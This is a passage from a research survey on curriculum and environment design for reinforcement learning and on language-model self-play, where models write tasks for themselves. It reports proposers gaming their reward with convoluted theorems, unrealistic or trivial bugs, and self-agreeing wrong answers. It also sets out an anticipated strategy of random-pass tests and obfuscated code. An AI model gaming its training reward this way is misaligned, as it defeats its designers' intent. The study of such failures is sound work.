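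Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), scores each level by

p(1 − p),

which they call its learnability. A high p means that the learner often succeeds and so has good attempts to learn from, while a high 1 − p means that it has room to improve. The score is 0 for levels that the learner always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. With its default settings, SFL works as follows:

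1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the current agent play each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate each level's learnability and keep the 1,000 highest.
3. Train for 50 rounds, drawing half of the levels from this set and generating the other half at random.
4. Discard the set and start again.

In the simple case above, learnability equals positive value loss with a perfect value function. SFL mainly improves on positive value loss by playing the level several times to measure p, instead of relying on the value function's predictions.

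Rutherford and colleagues also tested agents on 10,000 random solvable levels instead of a few levels designed by people. They found the levels on which each agent did worst and had the agent play those again, so that bad luck in the first attempts wouldn't count. In the single-robot task, all the methods did about equally well over the whole set, but SFL's agents did better on their worst levels. SFL's agents also did best on their worst levels in the standard mazes. With several robots, SFL beat the established methods, which had failed to improve on random levels.

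An ideal score of 1 − p, restricted to levels known to be solvable, is close to true regret and matched SFL. It performed poorly when impossible levels were included, because an impossible level always has the highest score, 1. This supports the theory behind regret but shows how much the score depends on knowing which levels are solvable.

### Regret that training can't remove

The two identical doors in the table cause a different problem. The goal is behind the left door on one level and the right door on another, and the learner sees the same thing on both. If it chooses left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q on the first level and q on the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, however long the learner trains.

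Practice reduces regret on ordinary levels. Once it falls below 0.5 on all of them, a regret maximiser trains the learner only on the doors, although it has nothing more to learn there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). In their version, the learner walks down a corridor to a fork and gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing gives 0 on average, so regret at the fork is 1. Their ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so the fork has higher regret even when the learner can't solve any of them.

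A learner that guesses at the fork and fails every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret, because no policy has a lower worst-case regret. The equilibrium guarantee is correct, but it allows a policy that fails on almost every level.

SFL doesn't necessarily prevent degenerate levels. A learner that guesses between left and right succeeds half of the time, which gives the level the highest possible learnability. If the learner instead always went left, it would always solve the level where left is correct and never the one where right is correct, so both would score 0.

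Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in several rounds:

1. Train with a regret-maximising level selector until regret stops falling, or for a fixed number of steps.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far.
3. Start a new selector that can't use levels the agent is unable to tell apart from the earlier ones.
4. Train the agent only in the new situations, then repeat.

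In theory, each round keeps the worst regret overall as low as possible and can't increase the worst regret on the remaining levels. In practice, the researchers used one network, updated it only on the new situations, and stopped after a few rounds, so the network preserved its earlier behaviour only approximately.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* compared ReMiDi with robust PLR using exact regret, so errors in estimating regret couldn't explain the results. When the selector could choose forks or ordinary mazes, robust PLR trained almost exclusively on forks, and its agents did poorly in ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on from forks to ordinary mazes, and its agents did better in the tests. In another version, the selector could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR chose the blindfold nearly every time, although its agents still solved many test mazes.

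A game with 64 levers gave the clearest result. One lever earns 1 and the others −1, and the selector decides whether the agent can see which is correct. If it can't, the rewards are ten times as large. A random guess then earns on average

10 × (1 − 63)/64 ≈ −9.7,

so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can never exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agents failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly when they could see the answer, and guessed equally well when they couldn't.

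In simulated robot tasks, some levels required the robot to walk and others required an action it had no way of knowing. After training with ReMiDi, a four-legged "ant" scored 257 at walking, compared with −50 after training with robust PLR. The other three robot bodies also did much better with ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues say that they designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and that it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because a single policy can often do well on every level, and partly because inaccurate regret estimates make the problem less severe. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations can arise on which levels, which is easy to calculate in a small maze but impractical in a large simulator.

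### Results from 2025 and 2026

No method leads on every benchmark. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares the methods on simulated four-legged robots, using five measures. Among the basic forms of PAIRED, robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL, ACCEL scored highest on four measures and PAIRED on the fifth. ACCEL beat random training on mixed terrain by 1% to 49%, depending on the measure. Robust PLR scored lower than random training on all five, by up to 16%.

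This reverses the ranking from the race tracks, where robust PLR was far ahead of PAIRED, so a trained designer can evidently still do well. Mead and colleagues combined a new regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, with a designer that gets feedback more often, which makes it easier to identify which of its choices raised regret. They report that the combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) trains a designer partly on artificial data, so that it needs less interaction with learners.

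SFL has the best published results on worst-case levels in mazes and robot navigation, but those results date from 2024. It has since become a common starting point. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for algorithms to solve, bases its level-design tasks on SFL. PLR also remains in use, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses PLR's formula to choose which stored levels to replay.

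Comparisons between the methods also depend on what the researchers hold equal. Parker-Holder and colleagues compared agents after the same number of training updates, which leaves out the play used only to score levels. In Rutherford and colleagues' single-robot task, robust PLR was 80% slower than SFL, and the version of ACCEL that trains only on replayed levels took roughly twice as long. SFL's extra play adds little time only because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor.

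Later regret-based methods still produce degenerate levels, though these are less often impossible. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) notes that these methods may keep selecting similar levels, and describes two responses. One adds a measure of the distance between levels, and the other favours levels that lead the learner into situations it has rarely met. A level can be new to the learner and still impossible, so such measures must be combined with a score for how much the learner can improve.

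## Do language models that set tasks for themselves run into the same failures?

Language models that write their own training tasks run into the same failures as other level designers, and they can make a task worthless in more ways. Besides creating unsolvable tasks, as a maze designer does by blocking the path to the goal, they can write a question with no clear answer, a program whose output changes from run to run, or a theorem that is hard only because it is convoluted.

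In proposer-solver training, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts each one several times. Software called a verifier checks the answers. The proposer and solver can be separate models or one model with two sets of instructions, and both usually learn by reinforcement learning. The solve rate s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed.

If the proposer's reward for each task were 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, its best choice would be an impossible task, as it is for a minimax adversary. According to *Skill Self-Play* (2026), training a proposer only on the solver's success rate often leads it to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to give the reward of 1 − s only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Most systems also check that a task is valid before using it for training.

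### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model on short Python programs that it wrote itself. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden from the solver:

- **Deduction.** The solver gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver gets the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
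- **Induction.** The solver gets half of a set of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also works on the other half.

For the first two types, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. Every valid task therefore has a solution, although it may be too hard to find in practice. For example, a program could hash its input, as websites do with passwords, leaving the solver almost no chance of recovering an input from the output.

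The checker rejects a program if it raises an error, returns nothing, uses packages that could damage the computer it runs on, or gives different outputs in two runs. Zhao and colleagues settled on two runs to save computing time, which leaves a possible loophole, though not a reported one. A program that returned 0 or 1 at random would pass half of the time, and a solver that guessed between them would succeed in about half of its attempts, so the task would look moderately difficult.

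A proposal that fails the checks earns −1. A valid one earns 1 − s, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths and coding tests from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the score was 45.4, so the proposer's reward accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points. The proposer's instructions included earlier tasks as examples to differ from, and removing those tasks lowered the score by 3 points.

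### Self-Play SWE-RL

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* applies the same idea to real software. A model with 32 billion parameters receives a software project with everything it needs to run, but no instructions for testing it. The model then plays both roles:

1. As the bug injector, it finds tests that the project passes and writes a script to run them.
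2. It breaks the code, either by deleting parts of it or by undoing improvements recorded in the project's history.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
4. As the solver, it receives the broken project and the test changes in reverse, and writes a repair.
5. The system restores the original test files and runs them. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

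Weakening the tests makes the bugs more like real ones, which often survive because no test catches them. It also removes the need for a written bug report, because the solver can learn from the reversed test changes what the code should do. The researchers had tried having the model write bug reports, but these copied the test changes, made little sense and were all alike.

The solver can't pass by editing the tests, because the system restores them. It can't look up the original code either, because the system deletes the project's history. If a repair fails, the system can turn the result into a new bug for another attempt, but only once per bug.

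Before the solver sees a bug, the system checks that:

- enough tests pass on the original code
- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of tests fail
- weakening the tests hides some of those failures
- restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass

The last check stops the injector from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. The original code passes the tests, so each task has a known solution and needs no separate solvability check.

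The injector earns −1 if a check fails, −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. With eight attempts per bug, a bug that the solver fixes once earns 0.775, and one that it fixes seven times earns −0.575. If the solver's true chance of fixing a bug is p, the injector's expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

The last term reflects the chance that all eight attempts fail, which makes extremely hard bugs a bad bet. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26. (The researchers put it at around 0.2.)

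Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. The standard error on the first is about 2 points, so that gain is very unlikely to be noise. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected for the same projects.

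Over all 1,231 problems, self-play did better than training on either role alone. Training only the injector made performance worse, since the model never practised repairs.

Rewarding the injector for difficulty made little difference. An injector that received +1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them did almost as well as one whose reward depended on the solve rate. The researchers suspect that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard. The injector's instructions had a clearer effect. When it was told only to introduce bugs, it made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least.

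### The proposer's reward and regret

For valid tasks, Absolute Zero and Self-Play SWE-RL use the same reward on different scales. A reward of R in Absolute Zero corresponds to 1.8R − 0.8 in Self-Play SWE-RL.

R is also an estimate of regret, because it equals the solver's best result on a task minus its average result. The best result is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. PAIRED uses the same subtraction but takes the best result from a second player, the antagonist. With one solver providing both numbers, the proposer has no antagonist to collude with, but the estimate can still be wrong. In the table, s is the solver's true success rate.

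| Task | True regret | Reward of 1 − s | Reward of 1 − s, or 0 if never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, solved in a quarter of attempts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Solvable, never solved so far | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any answer passes a quarter of the time, at random | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Giving the proposer no reward for unsolved tasks discourages impossible ones but, like MaxMC, gives no credit for solvable tasks that are still too hard for the solver. As in PAIRED, a lucky success can also be mistaken for skill. Systems therefore need a validity check as well as a good reward. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, discards tasks if software can't verify whether the solver has completed them, and gives the proposer no reward for them.

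For some tasks that have no verifier, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers match it, and 0 otherwise. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers would therefore earn the full reward.

### Training without the validity check

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the validity check by switching it off. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs it had written, as in the deduction tasks of Absolute Zero. The check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In some runs, the solver earned reward for matching Python's output, and in others for agreeing with its other answers to the same question.

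The table gives the share of test programs whose output the solver predicted correctly. Before training, it was about 0.14.

| Solver's reward | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Python's output | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreeing with its other answers | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

Without the check, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on details like how Python displays decimals or the order in which it happens to store items. A solver can't learn from such programs, even with the correct reward.

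Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program outputs exactly one whole number. Without the check, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy, but those rewarded for agreement still got worse. A solver can agree with itself most easily by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. In the Python version, solvers rewarded for agreement agreed almost perfectly within about 200 training steps and were almost always wrong.

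When a check lets some invalid programs through, the damage can also go unnoticed at first. With the agreement reward, admitting 20% of the invalid programs lowered accuracy only from 0.674 to 0.651, but admitting 40% lowered it to 0.004. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only the average would have missed the collapse.

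Pu and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tried was enough without it. However, their proposer earned 1 − s even when the solver never succeeded, so unsolvable tasks earned the highest reward. They didn't test the corrected reward from Absolute Zero, which would probably not have been enough either, since it still rewards tasks with random outcomes.

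### Valid tasks that teach little

A proposer can also degenerate when all its tasks are valid and the solver can solve the ones that earn reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this while training a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. They wanted the model to solve as many as possible of 3,323 maths problems. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver tried to prove it eight times. The proposer earned nothing for theorems the solver never proved or for the easiest 30%. For the rest, it earned 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeeded.

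After about 4 million generated outputs, the proposer began to write long theorems whose conclusions were lists of alternatives joined by "or". Their share rose above 80% and approached 100%, compared with less than 10% among the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more solvable theorems to practise on, but these helped it little with the original problems.

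Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which scores how clear each theorem is and how relevant it is to the unsolved problem. The proposer's reward is multiplied by this score. They estimate that with unlimited training the solver would solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small given that their estimates can vary by about 1.1 points, but the solver trained with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The Guide doesn't learn, and the researchers wrote its instructions after studying the flaws in a long test run, so it may miss new kinds of bad theorem.

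The proposer trained without the Guide gamed its reward, but it was still more useful than an untrained proposer, because the solver soon mastered everything the untrained one wrote.

The solver can also cause the proposer to stop learning. With a different training algorithm, the solver gave nearly the same answer every time, so it solved most theorems either always or never. The proposer then received almost no reward to learn from, much like PAIRED's level designer when both players failed on every maze.

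*Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* reports a similar problem with software bugs. Tests can confirm that a repair is correct, but not that a bug is realistic. The bug generator drifted away from realistic bugs, and the model got better at fixing its own bugs and worse at fixing real ones. Rewarding the generator for bugs similar to a small reference set, and also training the solver on that set, raised the average repair rate by 7.2 points over ordinary self-play. Self-Play SWE-RL did improve on real problems, perhaps because its injector starts from real projects and can bring back old bugs from their history.

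### Observed and anticipated failures

| Failure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous programs fill the training data | Pu and colleagues | Observed with the check switched off |
| The solver agrees with itself on wrong answers | Pu and colleagues | Observed with the check switched off |
| Long, convoluted theorems | Bailey and colleagues | Observed |
| Unrealistic bugs | *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* | Observed |
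| Trivial one-line bugs | Self-Play SWE-RL | Observed with simple instructions |
| Repairs that only satisfy the visible tests | Self-Play SWE-RL | Anticipated, not observed |
| Tests that pass at random | Self-Play SWE-RL | Anticipated |
| One kind of task made ever harder | Self-Play SWE-RL | Anticipated |

The last two come from a theoretical argument that a capable enough injector could earn its best possible reward whatever the solver learned. It could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the system required repeatable results, the test could base its result on a random-looking number calculated from the solver's code, so that each repair would always get the same result but different repairs could get different ones. If the injector couldn't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program itself and make the code too confusing for the solver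 to find it. The researchers add that a model unaware of how its training works might never find such a strategy, however intelligent it is.

The injector could also control difficulty by chaining tasks. If the solver succeeds at each of six independent tasks 80% of the time, it completes all six in about 26% of attempts, which is close to the injector's ideal. Once the solver's success rate on each task reaches 95%, a chain of 26 tasks brings the overall rate back to about 26%. The solver would be practising the same narrow skill throughout. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for where a task moves the solver rather than for the task's difficulty, which could in principle reduce the reward for such chains.

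Self-Play SWE-RL recommends basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and stopping training before the bug injector moves far from its original instructions. In Go, by contrast, longer self-play can keep improving a program because neither player can change what counts as a win.
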